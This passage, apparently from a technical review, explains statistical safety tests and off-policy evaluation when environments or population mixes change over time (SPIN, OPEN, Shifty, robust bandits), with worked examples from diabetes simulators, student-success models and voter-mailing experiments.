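Earlier researchers ruled out arbitrary change by limiting how much the environment can differ from one episode to the next. Let ε_R be the largest change in the average reward for any decision in any situation. Let ε_P be the largest change in the probabilities of what happens next, adding up the absolute changes over all possible next states. Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any model then satisfies

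|ρ(π, k) − ρ(π, k + h)| ≤ L·h, where L = γ·R_max·ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

and R_max is the largest possible reward. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound, meaning a limit on the rate of change.

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and both change rates at 0.01, the first term is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.9 and the second is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. Performance can therefore change by up to L = 1.0 per episode. The maximum return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so returns range from −10 to 10 and the bound excludes nothing after 20 episodes. With γ = 0.99, L is 100, which equals the maximum return, so the bound excludes nothing after two episodes.

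The square in the first term comes from two separate accumulations. If d_i(s) is the discounted share of time that the model spends in state s during episode i, the proof first shows that

(1 − γ)·|ρ(π, i) − ρ(π, i + 1)| ≤ R_max·Σ |d_i(s) − d_{i+1}(s)| + ε_R.

A small change in the transition probabilities leads the model into different states, and these differences can add up over the episode to γ·ε_P / (1 − γ). Dividing both sides by 1 − γ converts the average reward per step into a return and introduces the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

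Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds exactly, but they set γ to zero, which makes the large term vanish. That term can also be nearly exact. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a patient earns a reward of 1 per step while stable and −1 per step after a collapse, from which there is no recovery. The return is 10 while collapse never happens. Then the probability of collapse rises to 0.005 per step, a total change of 0.01 across the two outcomes. The return V now satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.995·V − 0.005 × 10), so it falls to 9.14. This loss of 0.86 is close to the 0.9 that the bound allows, so an analyst who knows only the two change rates cannot assume a much smaller loss.

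Theorists still use conditions of this kind. For instance, *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses the sum of the changes in rewards and transition probabilities over time to bound a learning algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible results. Because the bound applies to the total, it gives no guarantee about any single replacement.

### Assuming a smooth trend

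In many real problems, performance moves far less than the bound allows. A patient's response to a drug, a customer's interests and a robot's battery all tend to change gradually. Chandak and colleagues therefore make their assumption about performance itself. For every model π,

return expected in episode i = φ(i)·w + noise,

where φ(i) is a short list of functions of time, such as sine and cosine waves, and w is a list of weights that can differ between models. The noise has mean zero and is independent from one episode to the next, but its size may vary. If φ contains only a constant, the trend is a flat line and the assumption reduces to stationarity.

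This assumption is much weaker than assuming that nothing changes, but it is still strong. The number of functions is fixed while the number of episodes can grow without limit, so the trend must have a lasting overall pattern, such as a repeating cycle. Chandak and colleagues suggest using goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the chosen functions suit the data. These tests can show that a trend fits the records badly, but they cannot rule out that a well-fitting trend will stop holding after the records end.

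### How SPIN forecasts and tests a replacement

SPIN divides the records between search and safety test, as ELF and THEIA do. For each candidate, it then works as follows.

1. Estimate what π would have earned in each past episode. SPIN multiplies the reward at each step by the π/β ratios of all decisions up to that step, then adds up the discounted results. Different models may have been in use in different episodes, and each episode uses the probabilities of its own.
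2. Fit a trend to these estimates by ordinary least squares, with the episode number as the input.
3. Extend the trend to episode k + h. If the chosen model will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN forecasts its average over all of them.
4. Put a confidence interval around the forecast.

The search looks for the candidate with the highest lower bound. The safety test applies the earlier comparison with the baseline to forecasts, so the candidate's lower bound must be higher than the baseline's upper bound. Each bound has failure probability δ/2, so the chance that either is wrong is at most δ. The organisation then collects more records with whichever model is in use and repeats the process.

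The interval is the new part. The bank or hospital has only one sequence of episodes and one forecast from it, so it can't directly see how much the forecast would vary. Student's t-test, already doubtful for weighted estimates, fits even less well here because the noise differs between episodes. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics that creates alternative histories by randomly flipping the signs of the regression errors.

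Suppose a candidate has estimated returns of 9, 7, 8, 5 and 6 in five episodes, and the analyst fits a straight line to forecast episode 7. The table shows one round of coin flips, in which the errors for episodes 3 and 4 change sign.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Forecast for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | |
| Fitted line | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
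| Error | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.6 | |
| Error after flips | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | |
| Alternative history | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Refitting the line to the alternative history moves the forecast from 3.8 to 4.8. The 32 possible patterns of flips give forecasts from 1.9 to 5.7. SPIN divides each forecast's distance from the original by its own estimated standard error, and uses the spread of these ratios in place of Student's distribution. Each error keeps its size and its place in time, so a noisy episode stays noisy in every alternative history. More familiar bootstraps either shuffle errors between episodes, which assumes equal noise, or resample blocks of time, which assumes stationarity.

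If the baseline returns a steady 5 in this example, the candidate's average of 7 is better, but its forecast of 3.8 is worse. Given enough data, a test that assumes stationarity could approve the candidate, but SPIN would not.

### Two simulated applications

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated shop and a simulated patient. In the shop, a system recommends products to a customer whose interest in each of them follows a seasonal cycle. The baseline recommends each product with probability proportional to its initial reward.

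The patient has type 1 diabetes and comes from an open-source version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The model sets each insulin injection by the formula

injection = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that a clinician tunes to the patient. With a reading 60 units above target, a 60-gram meal, CF = 30 and CR = 10, the dose is 2 + 6 = 8 units. If the patient later becomes more sensitive to insulin, those 8 units could push blood glucose dangerously low. In the experiment, the patient's sensitivity and other bodily characteristics swing back and forth between two settings, and the baseline has values of CF and CR that are close to ideal on the first day. The effect on performance need not follow the waves that SPIN fits, so this case also tests what happens when the trend assumption is only roughly true.

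The researchers varied the speed of change from 0 (no change) to 3 and allowed a failure rate of 5 percent. At each speed, they averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm's adjustable parameters, because a real user may not find the best settings. For comparison, they used a 2015 safety test by Thomas and others, which compares average performance over past episodes. That test is still a common baseline. For example, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compares a new method with two versions of the test on synthetic data, and reports that the new method wrongly approved a replacement at most 5 percent of the time.

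For the shop, the table shows how often, in percent, a model worse than the baseline was in use, with the average improvement over the baseline in brackets. Each split lists the share of records used for the search, then the share used for the test.

| Algorithm | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test assuming stationarity, 50–50 | 0.0 (0.85) | 19.8 (0.12) | 15.3 (0.07) | 11.9 (0.07) |
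| SPIN, 50–50 | 0.0 (0.62) | 4.7 (0.28) | 6.4 (0.21) | 6.6 (0.18) |
| SPIN, 75–25 | 0.0 (0.56) | 3.6 (0.22) | 5.1 (0.17) | 5.4 (0.14) |
| SPIN, 25–75 | 0.0 (0.48) | 4.6 (0.29) | 6.5 (0.21) | 7.0 (0.19) |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 (0.73) | 37.6 (0.22) | 40.2 (0.16) | 38.6 (0.19) |

When conditions didn't change, SPIN improved less than the stationary test (0.62 against 0.85) because it used data to estimate a trend that didn't exist. As soon as conditions changed, SPIN was safer and improved more. Its failure rate exceeded 5 percent at speeds 2 and 3, though Chandak and colleagues describe these rates as near the target. For the diabetes patient, the two tests brought similar improvements, but only SPIN kept failures near 5 percent. The stationary test sometimes released better models than SPIN did, but it also released worse ones, which cancelled the benefit.

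The last row shows that forecasting alone is not enough, since the search often picks a model whose forecast is too high by chance.

### Why slow change was more dangerous

In the shop, the test that assumes stationarity failed most often at speed 1, the slowest change, although one might expect faster change to cause more failures. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the width of the confidence intervals. Fast change makes the recorded results fluctuate more, which widens the intervals, so the test rejects candidates and the baseline stays in use. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow, so the test approves candidates on evidence that no longer holds.

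For example, suppose a candidate's measured advantage over the baseline averages 0.4 across 25 episodes. If change is slow and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-sided 95 percent t-interval has a margin of 0.17, and the candidate passes. If faster change raises the standard deviation to 2, the margin is 0.68 and the candidate fails. Neither calculation accounts for whether the advantage was shrinking towards the end.

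This is evidence against the common view that assuming stationarity does little harm when change is slow. An analyst would be tempted to ignore a decline like the lending example's 0.06 points a year. However, the percentages measure only how often a worse model was in use, not how much worse it was, so slow change may cause more violations but smaller ones. Fast change also produced a failure rate of 11.9 percent, more than twice the limit.

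### Where SPIN's guarantee stops

Chandak and colleagues rule out sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied such jumps in simulated robots that keep learning while they work. Some robots lost a limb and later got it back, and a robot arm had to switch between tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. The algorithms were given the timing of each change, which an organisation often would not know.

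The safety rules stayed the same, but safety violations still rose after the changes. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour, had a burst of violations when the arm moved to a new task and another when it returned to that task later. A method that also protected what the robot had learned from earlier tasks avoided the bursts but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. No method combined safety, performance and memory of earlier tasks in all the environments.

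SPIN's guarantee is also only asymptotic. Chandak and colleagues prove that the intervals reach the right coverage as the number of past episodes goes to infinity, provided that the trend consists of sine and cosine waves and the episodes are independent. With finitely many episodes, the failure rate can exceed δ, as it did in the product recommendation experiment.

The independence condition fails to some extent in practice, because the records from earlier episodes determine which model runs in later ones. SPIN also reuses test records, adding new ones to the old for each safety test. Ideally, each test would use only new records, but this would leave few for each test. Chandak and colleagues judge the resulting error negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity. Their experiments support this for the settings they tried, but it is not part of the proof.

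### Change caused by the model's own decisions

SPIN also assumes that past decisions have no effect on how the environment changes. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. In their terms, passive change comes from outside, active change is caused by the model's decisions, and hybrid change combines the two. Active change is a kind of performative shift.

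Their introductory example is a robot that does a task each day by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both options. If each day of running reduces the reward by 1 percent, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day after 23 days. Over 100 days it earns about 634, compared with 800 for a robot that always walks.

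A method designed for passive change would recommend running every day, because on any given day running is better. SPIN's constraint has the same weakness because it compares the two models in the same future episode. The motors are equally worn in that episode whichever model is used, so the model that recommends running always scores higher, 10 to 8. The comparison cancels any loss that affects both models equally, including one that the replacement has caused.

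The forecast can also be wrong. If the records come from a robot that mostly walks, the estimated returns of running decline only slowly, because the robot ran too little to cause much wear. Once the model that makes it run is in use, the returns decline faster than forecast.

To deal with this, Chandak and colleagues assume that conditions change according to a fixed rule. They assume that, given a model's performance in this episode and which model is running, the probabilities for its performance in the next episode do not depend on the date. Their method, OPEN, estimates this relationship from the records with two sets of importance weights. The weights for episode i + 1 correct for the decisions π would have made in that episode, as before. The weights for episode i correct for the effect π would have had on the environment.

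OPEN then forecasts performance by regressing each episode's estimated performance on the previous episode's. Because the inputs to this regression are noisy estimates, the estimated slope is biased towards zero. If the noise is as large as the real variation, the estimated slope is half the true one. OPEN reduces this bias by first predicting each input from the estimate for the episode before it.

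In simulations of the robot, a car with a deteriorating engine, air ambulances and a diabetes patient, OPEN often predicted future performance more accurately than methods that ignored change or allowed only for passive change. However, its forecasts can have high variance because it multiplies weights across two episodes instead of one. With ten decisions per episode and a weight of 2 for each decision, the combined weight is about a million. This variance sometimes made the forecasts unreliable when change was fast. OPEN also provides no confidence interval or safety test, so its forecasts can indicate that a model may cause damage but cannot certify that a model is safe.

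### Forecasting from the calendar

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticise the regression on time that SPIN takes from earlier work. If the analyst divides the records into many periods, each period has few records, so its estimate is noisy. They also argue that a period's number gives too little information to predict the future.

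Their alternative uses recurring calendar features, such as the day of the week or the season. To estimate performance on a future Monday, it counts each past Monday about seven times and excludes other days from the weighted part of the estimate. A separate prediction of rewards, fitted to all the records, corrects for differences between Mondays. Finer features, such as "Mondays in December", reduce bias but increase variance because they leave fewer records.

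Shimizu and colleagues tested the method on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, training on July 2020 and evaluating on August and early September. They measured how much of each recommended video people watched, as a multiple of its length. The learned model scored 1.67, compared with 1.39 for regression on time and 1.48 for a simpler method that assumed stationarity. But its score had a standard deviation of 0.63 over the ten runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap to the simpler method is about 0.22, larger than the gap of 0.19. In synthetic data with little calendar structure, the method did about as well as the older ones. Like OPEN, the method has no safety guarantee, and a bank with one year of records couldn't use it to find out how next year will differ.

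### A treatment model meets new patients

SPIN's diabetes experiment follows one patient whose body changes. In practice, a treatment model is also used on different patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng built a simulator to test whether safety carries over from one patient to another in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump, in children, adolescents and adults. The model recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient may decline them.

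Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms meant to respect safety constraints, including CPO. For each diabetes type and age group, they trained each algorithm on a single patient in one-day episodes, then tested it on nine other patients for seven simulated days at a time. These patients differ in hidden characteristics such as insulin sensitivity, so the same dose after the same readings has a different effect, which appears as concept shift in the model's data.

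The researchers required blood glucose to be between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80 percent of the time and a clinical risk index to stay below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits, on average, with the patient they had trained on, but all seven broke both with new patients. Their time in range fell from 83–89 percent to 74–78 percent, an average loss of about 10 percentage points, or roughly two and a half hours a day. The eighth algorithm had failed even with its training patient.

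The experiment shows that safety with one patient implies little about safety with another, even when both have the same disease and belong to the same age group. It doesn't refute SPIN or any other safety test, because the algorithms it tested enforce their constraints during training and do not produce a certificate in the Seldonian sense.

### Checking each dose before giving it

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield, a separate program that checks the model's recommendations during use and, unlike an alarm after release, can intervene before they take effect. Their shield predicts the patient's blood glucose over the next two hours for several possible doses and meals, using a forecasting model that adapts to the patient's recent history. It makes an action less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin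 and recommends carbohydrates.

The table shows how many of the eight algorithms met both limits, based on the averages that Kwon and colleagues report for each type of diabetes.

| Type of diabetes | Change in time in range, points | Met both limits without shield | Met both limits with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Type 2, with pump | +2.0 to +14.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Type 2, without pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | 0 | 3 |

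The shield helped in most cases but left 10 of the 24 combinations outside the limits. It can only adjust the underlying model's probabilities, so it did little for the worst model. For type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose levels more erratic with three of the algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often worsened results, because large insulin corrections caused low glucose, which led to extra meals that raised glucose again.

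Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shield against low blood glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, then glucose stays above 70 with the same probability. The threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10.

The forecasting model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, but the theorem depends on the largest overestimate, which can be much greater than the average. An unannounced meal or acute stress could also make the forecast wrong. The shield makes risky actions less likely but does not block them, so the model can still take an action the theorem does not cover.

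The shield's forecasts can adapt to a new patient because glucose readings show within hours how that patient responds. A bank that learns a loan's effect only after two years has no comparable way to check a decision before making it.

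## Income and student-success classifiers when the population mix changes

An organisation that has to wait years for outcomes may still know something about the people it will serve next. A university can see from school enrolments that more of its applicants will soon come from one region, and a bank that opens a branch knows which town it will serve. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a family of Seldonian classification algorithms that use this kind of knowledge. A Shifty algorithm has no data from the period of use, so it relies on the old records and the user's description of how group proportions may change. It returns a replacement model only if the safety test shows that the model will satisfy the constraint under the new proportions.

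The population mix matters whenever a model works better for some groups than for others. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) point out in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that the models universities use can wrongly predict failure more often for Black and Hispanic students.

Suppose a university's model makes wrong predictions for 4 percent of applicants in group A and 12 percent in group B. If 80 percent of applicants belong to group A, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 percent. If the mix changes to 50/50, the rate rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 percent. The model then violates a 7 percent limit that it used to meet, even though its accuracy for each group hasn't changed.

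### What has to stay the same within each group

Each record in Giguere and colleagues' setting has features X, a correct label Y, a fairness attribute S such as race, and a demographic attribute T, whose proportions may change. With a prime for the period after release, they make two assumptions:

Pr(T′ = t) ≠ Pr(T = t) for at least one group t, and

Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) = Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) for every group t.

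The first condition is only that a shift occurs. The second is more demanding because it requires everything within each group to stay the same. For example, applicants from group B must have the same distribution of exam scores as before, and a given score must lead to the same later grades.

The attribute T need not be the fairness attribute. Barrainkua and colleagues define demographic shift more narrowly, as a change in the proportions of the sensitive attribute itself. The wider definition is useful because a gap between two groups can depend on a third characteristic. For example, a model might predict a high income for 30 percent of white men, 20 percent of Black men, and 10 percent of women of either race. If half of each racial group are women, the rates are 20 percent for white people and 15 percent for Black people, a gap of 5 points. If the share of women falls to 20 percent in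 both groups, the rates become 26 and 18 percent, and the gap grows to 8 points with no change in the racial mix.

Shifty needs no π/β weights here, because the analyst's choice of model doesn't affect a person's recorded income or grades.

### Reweighting the records to a known mix

The simplest constraints that Giguere and colleagues consider have the form

g(π) = E[ H | ξ ] − τ,

where H is a measurement and ξ is a condition that selects the people whom the constraint covers. For the university's overall error rate, H is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and ξ includes everyone. For a limit on false positives among women, ξ would select women whose true label is negative.

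If the user knows the new proportions, the algorithm can estimate the future average from old records by giving each group the weight

new share of the group among people covered by ξ / old share of the group among people covered by ξ.

The proof starts from the future average, which is the sum, over groups, of each group's new average times its new share. Since the distribution within each group stays fixed, the old group averages can replace the new ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by the group's old share then turns the sum into a weighted average over the old records.

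In the university's example, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. The weighted error rate in the old records is 0.8 × 0.625 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 12 = 8 percent, which matches the error rate for an even mix of the two groups.

When the constraint covers only some people, the ratio of population shares gives the wrong weights. Suppose the constraint covers people with low incomes, who make up half of group A and 90 percent of group B. Under the old 80/20 mix, group B provides 0.18 out of 0.58, or 31 percent, of the people covered. Under the 50/50 mix, it provides 0.45 out of 0.70, or 64 percent. The correct weights are therefore 0.52 for group A and 2.07 for group B. Using the ratios of population shares, 0.625 and 2.5, would overstate the rate by 21 percent. Giguere and colleagues' formula makes this correction using the user's new population shares and the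 fraction of each group that ξ covers.

The algorithm must estimate those fractions from the records, but the confidence bound treats the estimates as exact. This should make little difference with thousands of records per group, but it could matter for a small group. The method also cannot increase the weight of a group that is missing from the records, for the same reason that π/β weights cannot evaluate a decision the baseline never made.

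Once each record has its weight, the safety test proceeds as before. Shifty-ttest, the version Giguere and colleagues tested, applies Student's t-test to the weighted measurements, so its guarantee is approximate for small samples. The search can use any training method without affecting the guarantee.

### The worst mix within a range

A university will rarely know next year's proportions exactly, so Shifty also accepts an interval for each group's share. It computes the upper confidence bound for the possible mixes within those intervals and returns the candidate only if the largest bound satisfies the constraint.

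Taking the largest bound doesn't require dividing δ among the mixes. Only one mix will occur, and the bound for that mix is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest bound is at least as high, so it is valid with at least the same probability.

If q is group B's share, the overall error rate in the example is 4 + 8q percent. When the share can be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, the error rate is highest at 60 percent, where it reaches 8.8 percent. The table also gives the confidence bounds for δ = 0.05, assuming the records have the old 80/20 mix and the sample rates equal the true rates.

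| Assumed share of group B | Worst error rate, % | Upper bound with 1,000 records, % | Upper bound with 10,000 records, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Exactly 50% | 8.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Between 30% and 60% | 8.8 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 |

Preparing for a shift raises the bound because the error rate is higher under a worse mix and because a few records from group B carry much of the weight, which widens the bound's margin. With 1,000 records, the margin grows from 1.2 points in the first row to 2.4 in the third. If the constraint allows an error rate of 9 percent, the candidate would satisfy it for every share between 30 and 60 percent, but the university would need about 146,000 records to prove it.

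In the last row, the intervals allow every possible mix, and the worst one consists entirely of group B. An organisation that will not assume anything about future proportions must therefore show that the model meets the constraint in each group separately. This may be sensible to require for an error rate anyway, but here the candidate could not pass at 9 percent with any amount of data.

With two groups and a single rate, the worst case is always at one end of the interval, so it is easy to find. With more groups, or a constraint that combines several rates, Giguere and colleagues search for it with a numerical optimiser. Their optimiser converges on the true maximum if it runs long enough, but if it stops early, it may miss the worst mix and return a bound that is too low.

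### Tests on census and university records

Giguere and colleagues ran their main experiment on the standard UCI Adult data set, which has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They kept only the records of Black and white people and trained classifiers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints concerned race, while the proportions of men and women changed. A second experiment used the Brazilian student records from Thomas and colleagues' work. The classifier predicted whether a student's grade average was above 3.0 out of 4, the constraints concerned sex, and the racial mix changed.

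The experiments tested Shifty with five definitions of fairness. The comparison with other algorithms used demographic parity and disparate impact, which limits the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The other algorithms were ordinary Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn. RFLearn is designed to stay fair under covariate shift without data from the period of use, but it offers no guarantee.

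After the shift, the competitors' models sometimes violated the constraints, while Shifty's did not. Giguere and colleagues also report that Shifty rarely returned No Solution Found with training sets of reasonable size, and that it lost no accuracy once it had enough data. They published the failure rates only as graphs, so the size of the competitors' failures is hard to compare.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with slightly adjusted versions of the original code and released the raw results. They confirmed that Shifty kept its guarantee, both for known proportions and for intervals, but could not confirm that it did so without losing accuracy. Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and optimisation methods, so a difference in accuracy might come from those rather than from the protection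 against shift. A second replication is Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*. The "not" sign in its title suggests that it was at least partly unsuccessful.

Shifty's theory permits any type of model, but Buchner and colleagues also question whether the method works with all of them. The original code trains models with CMA-ES, an optimiser that tries many variations of a model instead of calculating which way to adjust it. This takes more time, computing power and data than the usual training method for neural networks.

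All these experiments created the shift by resampling. The researchers drew training sets from a fixed population and evaluated the models on the same population with different group proportions. This design tests the algorithm well, because any excess violations must come from the algorithm. But it also makes the second assumption true by construction, so the results are not evidence that groups stay the same in practice when their proportions change.

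### When a group itself changes

Suppose the university certified its model for any share of group B between 30 and 60 percent, and the share turns out to be 50 percent. The new mix is within the certified range, but the error rate in group B has risen from 12 to 16 percent. The overall error rate is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 percent, which is above the supposed worst case of 8.8 percent.

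One explanation could be a concept shift, in which the same exam score no longer leads to the same grades because teaching or study habits have changed. Students changed how they studied during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, and *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift* (2025) warns that elaborate prediction systems can become inaccurate after such a change. Shifty's weights only adjust how much each group counts, so no choice of group proportions can show how exam scores will relate to grades next year.

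But the error rate in group B could also rise even if nothing changed for any individual student. Suppose two-thirds of group B are recent school leavers, for whom the model is wrong 8 percent of the time, and one-third are older students, for whom it is wrong 20 percent of the time. The group's average error rate is 12 percent. If older students become two-thirds of the group, it rises to 16 percent. Only the mix of students has changed, but this violates Shifty's assumption because the mix changed within group B.

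The university could deal with this second cause by defining T as a combination of group and age, which would make the assumption more plausible. But it would then need an interval for each of four proportions, and each category would have fewer records, which widens the confidence bound and makes the test harder to pass.

Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the assumptions are false for the chosen attribute or if the true mix lies outside the intervals. A user worried about the first possibility can add a margin, as the bank could for its savings constraint. Requiring the bound to be 4 points below the threshold would allow for a rise of up to 4 points in every group's error rate. Other tests guard against shifts of unknown form but limited size.

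For a constraint on delayed impact, a bank could multiply Shifty's weights by π/β to correct for both a new mix of applicants and a new model. This would not correct for a change in how a loan affects a borrower.

### What older records do to a model

Organisations often add data from earlier years to their training sets because they expect more data to produce a better model. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this practice under covariate shift and concept shift. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

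They began with simulated data covering 50 periods of 5,000 cases each. They trained a logistic regression on a window that ended just before the last period, tested it on the last period, and repeated this with windows that reached progressively further back. When nothing changed over time, longer windows helped a little at first and then made no difference. Covariate shift alone had no visible effect either. Under concept shift, performance was stable at first, then fell steadily as the window grew.

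The result for covariate shift depends partly on the set-up. The simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, as the model did, so the model learned the correct relationship from data anywhere in the range of features. A real model is only an approximation, and one that fits people from ten years ago may fit today's applicants less well even if the true relationship hasn't changed.

Yao and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a first-year student would return to the same college the next autumn, using the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. For each college, they trained on records from periods that ended in 2020 and started progressively earlier, and tested on students who entered in 2021. Adding older records improved performance slightly at some colleges and made little difference at others. At others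 still, performance rose and then fell as older records were added.

To explain these patterns, they estimated the concept shift between each training window and 2021 by comparing the outcomes of students with similar features. Because a change in the features also affects this comparison, they removed the part of the estimate that covariate shift could predict. Across all windows, neither kind of shift had a significant effect on performance. When they divided the windows into thirds by number of records, concept shift had a clear negative effect in the largest third (a coefficient of −0.54, p = 0.003). When covariate shift is zero, a rise of 0.01 in the concept-shift score goes with a fall of about 0.005 in AUC.

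This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The windows from one college share many of their records and all of their test students, so they are far from independent. The researchers also split the data only after finding nothing in the whole sample, and the only test year fell during the pandemic. Still, the result is in the same direction as in the simulation, where the researchers controlled the cause.

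For large training sets, Yao and colleagues found a positive interaction between covariate shift and concept shift. In their equation, this means that concept shift does less damage when covariate shift is larger. That would also fit their simulation, in which performance fell less under both shifts than under concept shift alone. Their claim that the shifts can compound each other's harm is therefore harder to accept.

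### When groups change at different rates

Concept shift also affected fairness, which Yao and colleagues measured as the largest difference in AUC between any two groups. In one simulation, the relationship between features and outcomes changed for one group but not another. As the window grew, the model became worse for the changing group and better for the stable one, because old records still described the stable group correctly and shifted the model towards fitting that group. When only the features of one group changed, the AUC difference stayed flat.

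In the simulations with two demographic attributes, the gap between the intersecting groups could shrink if the relationships shifted in the same direction and widen if they shifted in opposite directions. An analyst who compares sexes and races separately could therefore miss the group that the model serves worst.

At the colleges, the researchers compared four groups defined by sex and by whether a student belonged to an underrepresented racial minority. No group was consistently worst off. But AUC differed more between groups when concept shift also differed more between them (p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift had no significant effect (p = 0.92).

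Shifty therefore assumes that the kind of change that hurt performance in this study does not occur. Changes in the mix can still be harmful. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, whereas a safety constraint usually limits a rate or an average. In the university's example, the change in mix alone raises the overall error rate from 5.6 to 8 percent, even if the model ranks the members of each group as well as before.

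### Which old records to pool

An organisation can pool all its records and reweight them to the expected proportions if only the population mix has changed over the years, but pooling can invalidate the safety test if the groups themselves have changed. Suppose a model's error rate in one group has risen by 1 point a year, reached 12 percent in the latest year and will stay there. With 1,000 records a year and δ = 0.05, a test on the latest year alone gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 13.7 percent. Pooling three years lowers the bound to 11.9 percent, which is below the true rate, and pooling five years lowers it to 10.7 percent. If the constraint allows at most 11 percent, the model would pass the five-year test despite violating the constraint.

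Comparing each group's error rate from year to year would reveal a trend this strong, but the comparison is unreliable for small groups. For a group with 200 records a year and an error rate of 12 percent, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so an analyst could easily miss a 2-point rise from one year to the next. Yao and colleagues offer no method for finding when older data stop being useful.

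An organisation can partly solve this problem by using older records to search for a candidate and keeping the latest ones for the safety test. Because the guarantee depends only on the test, outdated patterns in the older records can't make the bound too low, though they may produce a worse candidate, which the test is more likely to reject. This approach leaves a smaller test set and therefore a wider margin, and the latest records still predate the release.

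## Voter mailings and fairness tests under the worst shift of a stated size

A university that uses Shifty has to say which groups' shares may change and by how much. Many organisations know only that next year will probably not be very different from last year. They can use distributionally robust evaluation, in which the analyst chooses a radius ε, considers every distribution within that distance of the recorded one, and scores the replacement model under the worst of them. If that score satisfies the safety constraint, the model is safe under any shift within the radius, whatever its cause.

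### Letters to Michigan voters

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, applied this idea to records of 180,002 Michigan voters from an experiment on turnout in the August 2006 primary election. The experimenters randomly assigned each of four letters to one voter in nine and sent nothing to the other five in nine, so the probability of each option is known exactly. The first letter was about civic duty, and the second said that researchers would observe whether the recipient voted. The third listed the household's voting history, and the fourth added the neighbours' histories and warned that the neighbours would learn who had voted.

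The task is to learn a model that chooses the best option for each voter. Sending everyone the fourth letter would probably produce the highest turnout, so Blanchet and colleagues penalized social pressure. A voter's score is 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus a penalty that rises from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the fourth letter. They set each penalty close to the average turnout under that option, so a model raises the average score only by finding people who respond unusually well.

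To create a realistic shift, they trained small decision trees on 100 of the 101 cities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every city. Cities differ in the age and habits of their voters, and probably in unrecorded characteristics, such as occupation, that affect how people respond to a letter. The table shows the scores across the 101 test cities in percentage points. The 5th percentile is the score the model exceeded in 95 percent of cities.

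| Radius ε used in training | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 9.9 | −11.0 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | −10.1 | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | −7.9 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | −6.8 | −4.1 | −1.9 |
| 0.4 | 8.6 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −2.0 |

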